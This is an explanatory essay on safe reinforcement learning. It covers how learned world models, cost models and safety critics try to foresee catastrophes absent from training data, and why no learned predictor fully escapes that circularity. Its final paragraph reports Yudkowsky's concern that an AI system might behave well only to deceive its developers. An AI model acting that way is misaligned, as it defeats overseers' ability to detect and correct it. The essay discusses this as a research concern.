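# Predicting catastrophes an agent has never observed from learned world models

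## The problem of learning about harms that must never happen

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions for a robot, a car or a power plant, improves by acting and observing the results. It works well when mistakes do little harm, but badly when one of the possible mistakes is a catastrophe, an outcome so harmful or so hard to reverse that it must not happen even once during learning. An agent that never causes a certain harm never collects an example of it. Researchers in safe exploration have spent close to two decades asking how such an agent could foresee the harm anyway.

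The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state (possibly partly by chance), and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

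A high average return can hide rare disasters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example with two policies, whose expected returns are 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. Under the standard aim of maximizing expected return, the first policy is better, although its return can fall to 44 + 2γ and the second's never falls below 310 + 2γ. Many safety methods therefore track harm with a separate number, the cost, and limit it.

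### Why trial and error fails

Most early successes of reinforcement learning came from model-free agents, which learn which actions earn reward without learning to predict what those actions will do. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) pointed out that such an agent, without prior knowledge, learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. They defined certain outcomes in three Atari games as catastrophes and counted how often they occurred. In Pong, for example, it was a catastrophe if the paddle moved too close to the bottom of the screen. Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

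Large penalties reduced the number of catastrophes but did not eliminate them. In Pong, the agent kept forgetting how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause one every so often to relearn it. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the forbidden move kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar et al., 2016) had described the same pattern a year earlier. It proposed a separate "fear model" with a permanent store of danger states, which are only a few steps from a catastrophe.

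Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, studied exploration in environments that, unlike a video game, do not restart after a mistake. They call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, so that every mistake can eventually be undone. Most exploration algorithms have guarantees that depend on this property, but real environments rarely have it. In their test world of square cells with heights from 1 to 5, an agent could drop down any cliff but could climb only one level at a time. A standard exploration algorithm, which treats unseen places as promising, led the agent into pits it could not climb out of.

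### Prediction in place of experience

An agent that cannot experience a harm may still be able to predict it, mainly by using three kinds of learned function. A world model predicts what the agent will observe next, given the past and a proposed action. A cost model scores how harmful a given state is now. A safety critic estimates how likely or how close failure is from a given state or action. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a safety critic to estimate the chance that a robot will later fall over or drop what it is holding.

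Someone climbing a ladder on wet grass uses rough versions of a world model, a cost model and a safety critic. The world model predicts that the ladder's feet will slide once there is weight on the upper rungs. The cost model rates a broken wrist as bad. The safety critic makes the climber uneasy on the third rung, before anything has gone wrong.

The critic is needed because an agent can receive a high reward in a state from which it can no longer avoid disaster. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) simulates a gas turbine whose combustion chamber hums at high output. Heavy humming damages the machine. The state consists of the fuel level f and the humming h. At each step the agent raises, holds or lowers the fuel by 0.05, and the humming then becomes the larger of 2fh and f/5, where f is the new fuel level. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)²,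 and any reward below −1 counts as fatal.

At f = 0.9 and h = 5, the reward is about 2.3, roughly twice what the best policy earns on average, but the agent can no longer save the turbine. Even if it cuts the fuel at once and keeps cutting, the humming rises to 8.5 and then to 13.6, and the second step brings a reward of about −4.7. The other choices end worse. Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical when no policy starting from it can guarantee avoiding a fatal step. A cost model that scores only the present would rate this state as safe.

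### The circularity and its early history

All three functions have to be learned from data, but learning to recognise a harm seems to require examples of the very harm the agent must avoid. Hans and colleagues faced this problem in 2008. They wrote that engineers can hardly specify a safety function in advance, so the agent has to learn one from the data it has already collected, and the function is useful for untried actions only if it extrapolates well enough. Their method also needed a backup policy to return the turbine from unfamiliar states to familiar ones. That policy came from an existing controller or from a teacher's demonstration of 324 steps, so some knowledge of safe operation came from outside the agent's own exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel relied on a milder assumption, that neighbouring states resemble one another, which lets an agent make informed guesses about states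 it has not seen.

García and Fernández stated the circularity early and plainly. They wrote that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some external knowledge, because random exploration has to visit a state before anything can label it undesirable. Their conclusion is broader than this reason, which covers only random exploration and leaves open what an agent with a good predictive model could do.

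A year later Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were more hopeful. They pointed out that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs only a little prior knowledge to tell which is safer. They accepted that engineers can often hard-code the avoidance of known dangers, as when a robot helicopter climbs automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground, but doubted that this would work for an agent running a power grid, which can fail in too many ways for anyone to list. They also proposed test environments in which catastrophes follow enough of a pattern for a clever agent to predict them, and warned that real catastrophes may be idiosyncratic.

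The next approach relied on human judgement. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) blocked catastrophic actions before the agent could carry them out. They noted that a lasting solution must generalise because there are infinitely many such actions. Saunders and colleagues had a human watch the agent for about four hours and trained a classifier to imitate the human's interventions. In Pong, about 120 blocked attempts were enough to prevent every later catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the dangers are more varied, deaths fell by a factor of fifty but did not stop. An early version of the classifier had failed there after the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where it could die without triggering a block. The classifier could therefore learn without the harms happening, but someone who could already recognise them had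 to be present.

Saunders and colleagues end the same paper by briefly suggesting that an agent might learn a good world model by exploring only safe regions, then use the model to work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. Chemists do something similar when they avoid a substance to which no human has ever been exposed. The suggestion comes close to the central question of the field, but the paper includes no experiment testing it.

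The problem recurs in several settings. *Learning to be Safe* lets the agent fail first where failure is tolerable, for instance in simulation, then uses the critic trained there on the real task. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the theoretical point that an agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot tell in advance whether a new one will turn out very well or disastrously. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for self-driving cars. A world model can predict only what its training data cover, and recordings of competent drivers contain very few of the mistakes whose consequences the car most needs to predict.

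### Foreseeing an event and judging it

To foresee a catastrophe, a system must predict what will happen and rate that outcome as bad. Several formal frameworks separate these two tasks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) requires a world model, which describes how the environment behaves, and a separate safety specification for a property the system should satisfy. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) represents harm as a yes-or-no variable H, and a fixed rule can give the probability of H for each resulting state. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, treats prediction and evaluation as different stages with different failures. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that accurate probabilities do not fix a badly specified cost, and that a plan with no violations inside the model can still be dangerous if the model leaves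 out the event that matters.

A driverless Waymo taxi recently misjudged a flooded road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), from the US road-safety regulator, describes how the empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The system appears to have detected the hazard but not rated it as bad enough to stop. The recall that followed potentially affected 3,791 vehicles. Waymo first responded by restricting driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, a use of external knowledge in García and Fernández's sense.

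The opposite failure occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise hired engineers to investigate and later published their findings. The car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. A better cost model for dragging a person would not have fixed this, because the software was wrong about what had just happened and therefore about what moving forward would do.

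This split matters for the circularity because the two halves may need different evidence. An agent can learn a lot from ordinary, harmless driving about how heavy objects move and how long they take to stop, but much less about which of the resulting states are intolerable.

### Outside the data

A situation is out of distribution for a model when it is unlike the data the model learned from. Predictions tend to get worse in such situations, often without warning. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which performs very poorly on noisy speech yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers.

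In such a place, a model should output its epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and would shrink with more data. More data would not reduce the randomness in the world itself. After a thousand stops on wet asphalt, a car's stopping distance will still vary a little each time, and another thousand stops will not remove the variation. When the same car first encounters black ice, it may have no good estimate of its stopping distance, and a few careful tests would help a great deal. García and Fernández make the same distinction between the inherent uncertainty of a random system and uncertainty about the system's parameters.

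An agent can reduce its epistemic uncertainty about most quantities by collecting data. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, a self-driving car should test its brakes when it encounters rain or snow, but only when the test is safe. No such test exists for a catastrophe, because the agent could get the missing data only by letting the catastrophe happen.

### Three kinds of unobserved harm

"Never observed" covers several situations, and the prospects for prediction differ between them.

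A hazard recorded elsewhere is one that the agent has not met but that appears in someone else's data. Waymo (2026) describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. The simulator can produce scenes that Waymo's cars never observed on the road, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. The question for such hazards is whether knowledge from the other data transfers to the agent's decisions. Waymo presented the flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, about two months before its car drove into the flood, so the ability to depict a hazard evidently does not ensure that the agent will act well when it appears.

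A recombined hazard is a danger whose parts have all been recorded separately but never together. To predict one, a model has to combine what it learned about each part. The Cruise crash is a fair example, because pedestrians, collisions between a person and a car, and cars pulling over after an impact are all familiar, and the danger came from their sequence. The classification depends on which records count. Human drivers have dragged people before, so if the data included enough police reports, the same crash would be a hazard recorded elsewhere.

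An unprecedented hazard is a danger that nothing in the available data resembles in the relevant way. Suppose a truck spills a newly invented liquid that catches fire under the pulses of a lidar, the laser sensor many driverless cars use to measure distance. The puddle looks like water, every record of shallow puddles suggests driving through, and no record connects a lidar with a fire. Such examples are always a little suspect, because whoever writes them has foreseen the danger by combining things already known, and a chemist who had studied the liquid might do the same before the first spill. If nobody has studied it, a learned model has very little to work from and may at most be able to signal that the situation is unfamiliar. Whether a learned world model can foresee a catastrophe missing from its data may therefore depend on the kind of hazard.

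## How imagined futures become a danger estimate

A robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles by its closed end will probably spill them. Anyone can recognise a spill in a photograph, but it is hard for an engineer to specify this danger in advance because nobody has a usable equation for how a soft bag, a gripper and a few dozen sweets move together. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduces a latent safety filter for such harms. A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces it with a backup action when a safety critic predicts failure.

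The system has five parts. An encoder compresses the camera images, a dynamics model predicts what an action will lead to, a classifier scores the predicted situation, a safety critic carries bad scores back to earlier moments, and a filter accepts or replaces the action.

### From camera images to a score

The world model consists of an encoder and a dynamics model. The encoder turns the current camera images and the robot's joint positions into a latent state z, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. In the Skittles experiment, z holds 384 numbers for each of 256 image patches. The dynamics model takes z and a proposed action a, and predicts the next latent state, z′. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states.

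Training the world model doesn't require anyone to judge what is safe. For the Skittles task, Nakamura and colleagues trained it on recorded images and actions, penalising the squared difference between the next latent state it predicted and the one the encoder computed from the real next image. Random movements, clumsy movements and failures are all useful training data.

Judgement comes in with the classifier ℓ(z), which should be positive for acceptable states and negative for failures. It is a cost model with the sign reversed. It learns from one set of images labelled safe and another labelled unsafe, by minimising

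average over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over unsafe images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)),

where δ is a positive number. If δ is 1, a safe image adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches 1, and an unsafe image adds nothing once its score falls to −1. An unsafe image with a score of +0.4 adds 1.4. If there are no unsafe images, the second average disappears, and a classifier that gives every state a score of 1 achieves a perfect loss without separating anything from anything.

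### Carrying the warning back in time

When the classifier recognises a spill, the sweets are already on the table. The safety critic V(z) has to give the warning earlier, and it does so by satisfying the equation

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

Here ℓ(z) is the score of the present state, a is an action available to the robot, and z′ is the state that the dynamics model predicts after a. Taking the maximum assumes that the robot will act as well as it can from now on. The minimum is the lower of the present score and the best future value the robot can still reach. When the equation is applied repeatedly, V(z) becomes the lowest score from now on under the policy that keeps this lowest score as high as possible. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, and Hans and colleagues called such a state supercritical. The equation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability,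 a branch of control theory that traditionally required known equations of motion and a failure condition written by hand.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so enough high rewards can outweigh a crash. Taking the lowest safety score over time avoids this, because later events can't raise it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) explains that this minimum records whether the robot ever entered the failure set.

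Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before a wall. Whatever the driver does, the car passes through three states with scores 2, 1 and −1, and the crash ends the episode. The values are calculated backwards from the last state, which has the value −1. The middle state has the value min(1, −1) = −1, and the first has min(2, −1) = −1. The critic therefore gives a warning while the car is still well clear of the wall. Adding the three scores instead would give 2, a positive total despite the crash.

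One step earlier, the driver could still brake or accelerate. If the score there was 3, braking led to a state with value 2, and accelerating led to the doomed state with value −1, then that earlier state's value is min(3, max(2, −1)) = 2. The state is safe, and a filter needs to block only acceleration.

Now suppose that nobody ever labelled a state like the last one, and the classifier gives it +1. The value of the last state becomes 1, the middle one gets min(1, 1) = 1, and the first gets min(2, 1) = 1, so the filter lets the car go. Even if the dynamics model predicted the car's position at the wall to the centimetre, the equation would pass the classifier's wrong score back to the earlier states uncorrected. An error in the dynamics model can have the same effect. If the model predicts that the car stops short of the wall, the −1 never enters the calculation. Cao and Bansal (2026) warn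 in *When World Models Lie* that the critic inherits such errors.

In practice Nakamura and colleagues used a discounted version,

V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

with γ slightly below 1. The change ensures that repeated updates settle on a single answer, but it also weakens distant warnings. With γ = 0.9, the values of the doomed car become −0.52, −0.8 and −1. If the car had already been unable to stop in two earlier states, with scores 4 and 3, their values would be about 0.25 and −0.17. A car four steps from an unavoidable crash would then count as safe. Setting γ closer to 1 reduces the problem, as does demanding a value well above zero before accepting an action.

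The latent space is too large to solve the equation exactly, so a reinforcement learning algorithm learns V and a backup policy together from imagined rollouts. Each rollout starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary point in that space might not correspond to any real situation. In a driving test, Nakamura and colleagues stopped the rollouts after 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a similar procedure with at most 16 steps. The robot does not move during this stage, so the critic can learn from thousands of imagined failures without causing a real one.

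### The filter at work

The filter takes the action another policy proposes, uses the dynamics model to predict the next state z′, and gets that state's value V(z′) from the critic. If V(z′) is above a threshold ε, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action with the highest value. In theory ε can be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.4 in one task and 0.3 in another to allow for numerical errors and delays.

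The first test used a problem with a known answer. A simulated car drives at a constant one metre per second and must steer around an obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The team trained the world model on 2,000 drives with random steering, and the simulator labelled the collisions. The true state has only three dimensions, so the team could compute the correct value on a grid. The learned critic agreed with this value about 98% of the time and misclassified a state as safe in 0.3% of cases. From 250 starting states in which a perfect driver could avoid the obstacle, the backup policy avoided it in 240. A comparison policy given the car's true position avoided it in 246.

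In the next task, a simulated arm picks up a green block from between two red ones. It may touch and tilt the red blocks but must not topple them. In one recorded failure, the critic reacted at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier reacted only at step 28, after they had fallen. The arm's policy had learned inside the same kind of world model, with a penalty for toppling blocks, but still toppled one in 36% of 50 trials. With the filter, it toppled one in 20% of trials, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%.

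The Skittles experiment used a real robot arm. The team recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 random ones, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag without a spill, and 150 in which it spilled the sweets. They labelled the visible failures by hand. They then trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from inside so that nothing fell out. Once the seal was removed, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In 3 of those 4, only one Skittle fell. With 15 trials per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which lost one sweet in 15 trials both with and without it. The filter also stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards but let them move it slowly from side to side. It still worked on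 bags in new colours, but failed in two of three cases with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer.

Nakamura and colleagues did not test how much the imagined future adds to what the cameras already show, but *WAtcher* (2026), a safety monitor for robot arms, provides some evidence. The monitor reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe cases) of 75.6% on one dataset when it had only the current camera views. Adding the future that the robot's policy had imagined while choosing its own action raised this to 76.5%. Adding a future imagined for the exact action under review raised it to 81.0%. The gain was moderate, and most of it depended on imagining the future for the action under review.

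### Whether the latent state keeps the danger

An encoder has to discard some information, which may include information about the hazard. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. If both histories lead to the same latent state, any critic that takes only this state as input will give them the same estimate.

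Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how many safe actions a filter must refuse when safe and hazardous steps have similar latent states. They simulated a ball rolling through a U-shaped maze with one block in a random place. Separate sensors give the ball's position and speed, but the block appears only in the camera image. The researchers sorted recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions, and defined the overlap as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse a hazard only by refusing everything else in its cell, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse while still refusing every recorded hazard.

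Mootz and colleagues compared three designs that use the safety labels at different points. The first trains a classifier on a finished world model, as in the Skittles experiment. The second also uses the labels to train the world model, as in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, where the classifier's loss flows back through the whole model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. For the practical test, they gave each design a trained classifier, which can make finer distinctions than the cells, and set its threshold so that it accepted about 2% of hazards.

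| Where the safety labels are used | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The separate encoder cut these collision rates to 6% and 1%. Mootz and colleagues also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the finished world model gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. The block was plainly visible in the images, but the world model's encoder had not kept it.

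The overall rate of 2% did not reveal this failure, because most hazards involved walls. The result comes from one maze and one world model. The Skittles filter used the same design that did poorly here, yet it worked, perhaps because it used DINOv2, a pre-trained image encoder that may keep more information about the scene.

### Earlier critics and what replaced them

Researchers used learned functions to estimate danger well before they had world models of this quality. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, whenever the agent ran into a catastrophe, the algorithm labelled the last k states before it as dangerous (1) and the earlier states of the episode as safe (0). A neural network F learned to predict these labels by training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. The agent then learned from the usual target minus λF(s′), where s′ is the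 next state and λ sets the strength of the fear.

The results depended heavily on the choice of k. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the unsuccessful agents registered danger only in the last five moves, when the pole could no longer be saved. The experimenters settled on k = 20. The safety equation does not need such a number because it computes the point of no return. It can also distinguish a state where an accident is unavoidable from one that merely happened to come shortly before an accident.

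Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the fixed window with a discounted probability of failure. Their critic satisfies

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · average of Q(s′, a′),

where I(s) is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action that the current policy picks in the next state. A certain failure k steps ahead gets the value γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9 the doomed car in the example above scores 0.81 at the start. The equation averages over what a particular policy would do, whereas the safety equation assumes the best possible policy. This creates a difficulty. If the data come from a reckless policy, even a careful action looks dangerous, because recklessness follows it. Srinivasan and colleagues dealt with this by training the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic was already restraining.

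In simulation, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4 with the critic, and about three times as often without it. The accompanying proof relies on the practice phase covering every state and action that comes up later.

Nakamura and colleagues tested a critic of this type in the block task, using the same world model and classifier as their latent safety filter. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the arm toppled a block in 28% of trials and left 4% unfinished. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced toppling to 22% but left 70% unfinished. With the latent safety filter, the arm toppled a block in 20% of trials and left none unfinished, although the filter's threshold also had to be chosen.

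Researchers still use critics that take a state and an action as input. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) reports one that predicted failures about 30 steps ahead on flat ground when something disturbed the robot. An earlier predictor, SafeFall, predicted them about 12 steps ahead.

A further approach punished violations inside imagined rollouts. In Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, an engineer writes a rule that says which states are unsafe, for instance those in which a running robot's head touches the ground. The algorithm treats every such state as a trap that pays −C for ever, and asks how large C must be for a safe action always to look better than an unsafe one. The answer is

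C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and H is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the violation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 if H is 10 and about 7.2 if H is 20. The longer a doomed agent can go on collecting reward, the larger the penalty has to be.

The guarantee holds only if the true next state is always among the model's possible predictions. In tests with four simulated robots and 10-step rollouts, the method caused far fewer violations than model-free methods, but it did not eliminate violations. It also ties safety to one task, because the penalty becomes part of that task's reward. The latent safety filter keeps safety separate from the task, so a single critic could safeguard a human operator and two different policies in the Skittles experiment.

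Later methods build on the latent safety filter. The filter switches abruptly to the backup policy, which can ruin a task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) corrected actions smoothly instead and doubled the rate of completed tasks compared with switching. This required a smoother classifier, because a steep jump in ℓ at the edge of failure produces a steep jump in V. AnySafe lets a user specify the failure at run time by supplying a picture of it, then scores the current latent state by how closely it resembles that picture. Cao and Bansal adjust the filter to observed prediction errors, so their use of uncertainty belongs with the methods that treat the unfamiliar as dangerous.

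### Where failures enter training

All of these methods predict harm before it happens in the task at hand, and each relies on some source of information about harm.

| Method | Source of failures | What identifies them |
|---|---|---|
| *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* | Catastrophes the agent has caused itself | A signal after the event, such as a lost life |
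| Srinivasan and colleagues | Failures in a practice environment | The function I(s) |
| Thomas and colleagues | Violations during training, and imagined ones | An engineer's rule |
| Nakamura and colleagues, Skittles task | 150 spills among 1,300 recordings | Labels added by hand |
| Cao and Bansal | 1,286 of 3,000 simulated recordings and 150 of 500 real ones | Failure labels |
| Agrawal and colleagues | A picture supplied at run time | The user, plus labelled pairs of similar states |
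| Mootz and colleagues | 16.8% of recorded steps | Contact in the simulator |

Failures are common in the training data. In Cao and Bansal's simulated task, where an arm has to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, more than two in five training recordings end in failure. Critics trained only on successful attempts lost 26% in accuracy at telling successes from failures, according to *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026).

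Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so they conclude that the world model, like the classifier, must be trained on some unsafe data. An engineer's rule, as in the work of Thomas and colleagues, can replace the classifier's labels, but it does not help the dynamics model predict how a robot falls.

AnySafe relies least on labels. In its driving test, the world model learned from 4,000 recordings with no failure labels, and during training the algorithm treated any recorded image as a possible failure. Someone must still supply an image that they know shows a failure. The system also needs labelled pairs of similar states to decide how closely a state must resemble that image to count as a failure.

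Setting the filter's threshold can also require recorded failures. Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration, a statistical method that runs the trained classifier on hazards left out of its training and sets the threshold so that the classifier would accept very few of them. The method cannot set a threshold without recorded hazards. Keeping the chance of accepting a new hazard below δ (not the δ in the classifier's loss) requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards that statistically resemble the new one. A 2% limit requires at least 49, and Mootz and colleagues used 598. A one-in-a-million limit would require at least 999,999.

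## The argument that no learned predictor removes the circularity

Each method described so far needed recorded failures, an engineer's rule or a person who could recognise a failure. Better engineering may never remove this need. The argument for that view runs in seven steps:

1. A learned predictor's verdict on an action depends on two things, the data it learned from and the assumptions its designers built in, such as which features it uses and which patterns it prefers.
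2. The data contain no example of the catastrophe.
3. Any such data fit at least two worlds, one in which some untried action is harmless and one in which it is fatal.
4. The data alone therefore cannot settle which world the agent is in, so the verdict on the untried action has to come from the assumptions.
5. An assumption that reliably gives the right verdict already contains some knowledge of what makes actions harmful.
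6. The only decisive test of that assumption is to take the action, which the agent must not do.
7. So no learned predictor removes the circularity.

The first four steps amount to a short proof. The disagreement is mostly about how much the last three establish.

### Two worlds with the same past

A hypothetical robot has a control panel with 21 identical buttons. It has pressed 20 of them many times, and each press turned on a lamp. Nobody has ever pressed the last one. Two possible worlds differ only in what that button does. In world A it also turns on a lamp, and in world B it releases the coolant from a reactor.

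As long as the robot has not pressed the last button, any record of its experience is equally probable in A and B. A predictor that has only this record must therefore give the same probability of catastrophe, p, in both worlds. The true answer is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the predictor's error is p in A and 1 − p in B. The two errors add up to 1, so the larger one is at least one half. For example, a predictor that outputs 0.01 has an error of 0.01 in A and 0.99 in B.

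Another million presses of the first 20 buttons would not help, and neither would a larger network. Splitting the predictor into a world model, a cost model and a safety critic would not help either, because all three learn from the same record. If the predictor uses random numbers, p can stand for its average answer, which is also the same in both worlds. The proof also applies to a human engineer who knows only the record.

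### Hume, Goodman and free lunches

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume imagined Adam on his first day, with perfect reason and no experience. Adam could not have worked out from the look of water that it would suffocate him, or from the warmth of fire that it would consume him. He also could not have survived learning about either harm first-hand. Hume argued more generally that all conclusions from experience rest on expecting similar effects from similar causes, and that defending this expectation by appealing to past experience would be "going in a circle".

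In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that similarity is ambiguous. He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits two rules that disagree about the next emerald. Similarly, call a button on the panel "lampish" if someone pressed it before today and it lights a lamp, or if nobody did and it releases coolant. All 20 tested buttons are lampish, and if the untested ones are too, they release coolant. The word sounds contrived only to people who already have a view about which properties are natural.

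The no-free-lunch theorems reduce the problem to counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, which gives four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both kinds in one combination, about one kind in two combinations, and about neither in the last. Averaged over the four combinations, it is right half the time, the same as guessing at random.

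Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version. Roughly, for any two learning algorithms, each does better than the other on unseen cases under equally many possible truths. This holds even if one of them always picks whichever method did worst on held-out data.

The result depends on how one measures error, and Wolpert also found that it fails for squared error. The panel shows why. If the two worlds count equally, the average absolute error is one half for every p, but the average squared error is one half when p is 0 or 1 and only a quarter when p = ½. Admitting uncertainty therefore gives a lower squared error than a confident guess, and these theorems don't prevent a predictor from being rightly unsure.

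The theorems also do not imply that all learners are equally good in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the equal weighting of all possible truths as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the real world. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is applied to. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the equal weighting as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible.

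### The regress of detectors

A designer could have a system detect unfamiliar situations instead of predicting harm, but a useful detector would have to ignore most differences, because every new situation differs from every old one in some respect. A detector that reacted to any difference would need no knowledge, but it would stop the agent at every step. A car that has encountered only red lorries should not stop for a blue one. If it has driven only on wet asphalt, though, it should react to a thin layer of clear ice, even though the ice changes far less of the camera image than the lorry's colour does.

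No neutral measure of similarity can make this choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention a precursor of the no-free-lunch theorems, Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling" from 1969. For example, four situations form 16 possible groups, counting the empty one. If each group counts as a property that its members share, any two situations have exactly four properties in common, so every pair is equally similar. To rate ice as more foreign than a blue lorry, a detector has to give some properties more weight than others.

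A learned detector gets its weights from data, but the data lack the cases that would show most directly which differences are fatal. A second detector trained to check the first has the same problem, because the data are consistent both with the first detector being right to ignore some difference and with it being wrong. The regress stops only when someone supplies weights from outside the agent's own record, or when the agent defers to a mentor (a human or a trusted policy).

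The regress is a real constraint, but a weaker one than people sometimes conclude. The detector needs to know which differences matter, and it can learn some of this without data on the harm itself. For example, a car can learn from small, harmless skids that grip matters and paint does not. But the detector cannot learn this way that a difference matters if that difference has never had any effect in its data.

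### What the proof does not establish

The argument supports a weak conclusion, that data without assumptions can never be enough. Wolpert, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, says that anyone who uses a learned model in the real world implicitly makes an assumption about the physical universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every purely data-driven procedure has a built-in bias. They add that many standard methods take both data and an explicit model chosen by the user, and that theorists can show such a method does as well as possible relative to that model.

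The proof does not support the much stronger conclusion that no learned predictor helps with new harms. The same reasoning would show that nobody can predict whether the last button lights a lamp or whether tomorrow's oatmeal will be tasty, yet learned predictors often make such forecasts successfully. They succeed because their assumptions fit the world, and the proof gives no reason to think that assumptions about harm can never fit it.

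Wrong assumptions matter more for catastrophes because a learner can't safely correct them through experience. A learner with a bad theory of oatmeal can correct it after a few bad breakfasts, but one with a bad theory of the last button either never presses it and never finds out, or presses it and finds out too late. The best-known arguments that come close to the strong conclusion depend on this lack of a second chance.

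In *AGI Ruin*, published in 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its builders intend. He writes that developers cannot train for alignment by running a lethally dangerous system, observing whether it kills its operators, and correcting it afterwards. They have to train in safe conditions and rely on the result to carry over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only in dangerous conditions, such as a system that looks well-behaved to deceive its developers. Developers could try to provoke such problems early, but they would first have to guess what all of them are.

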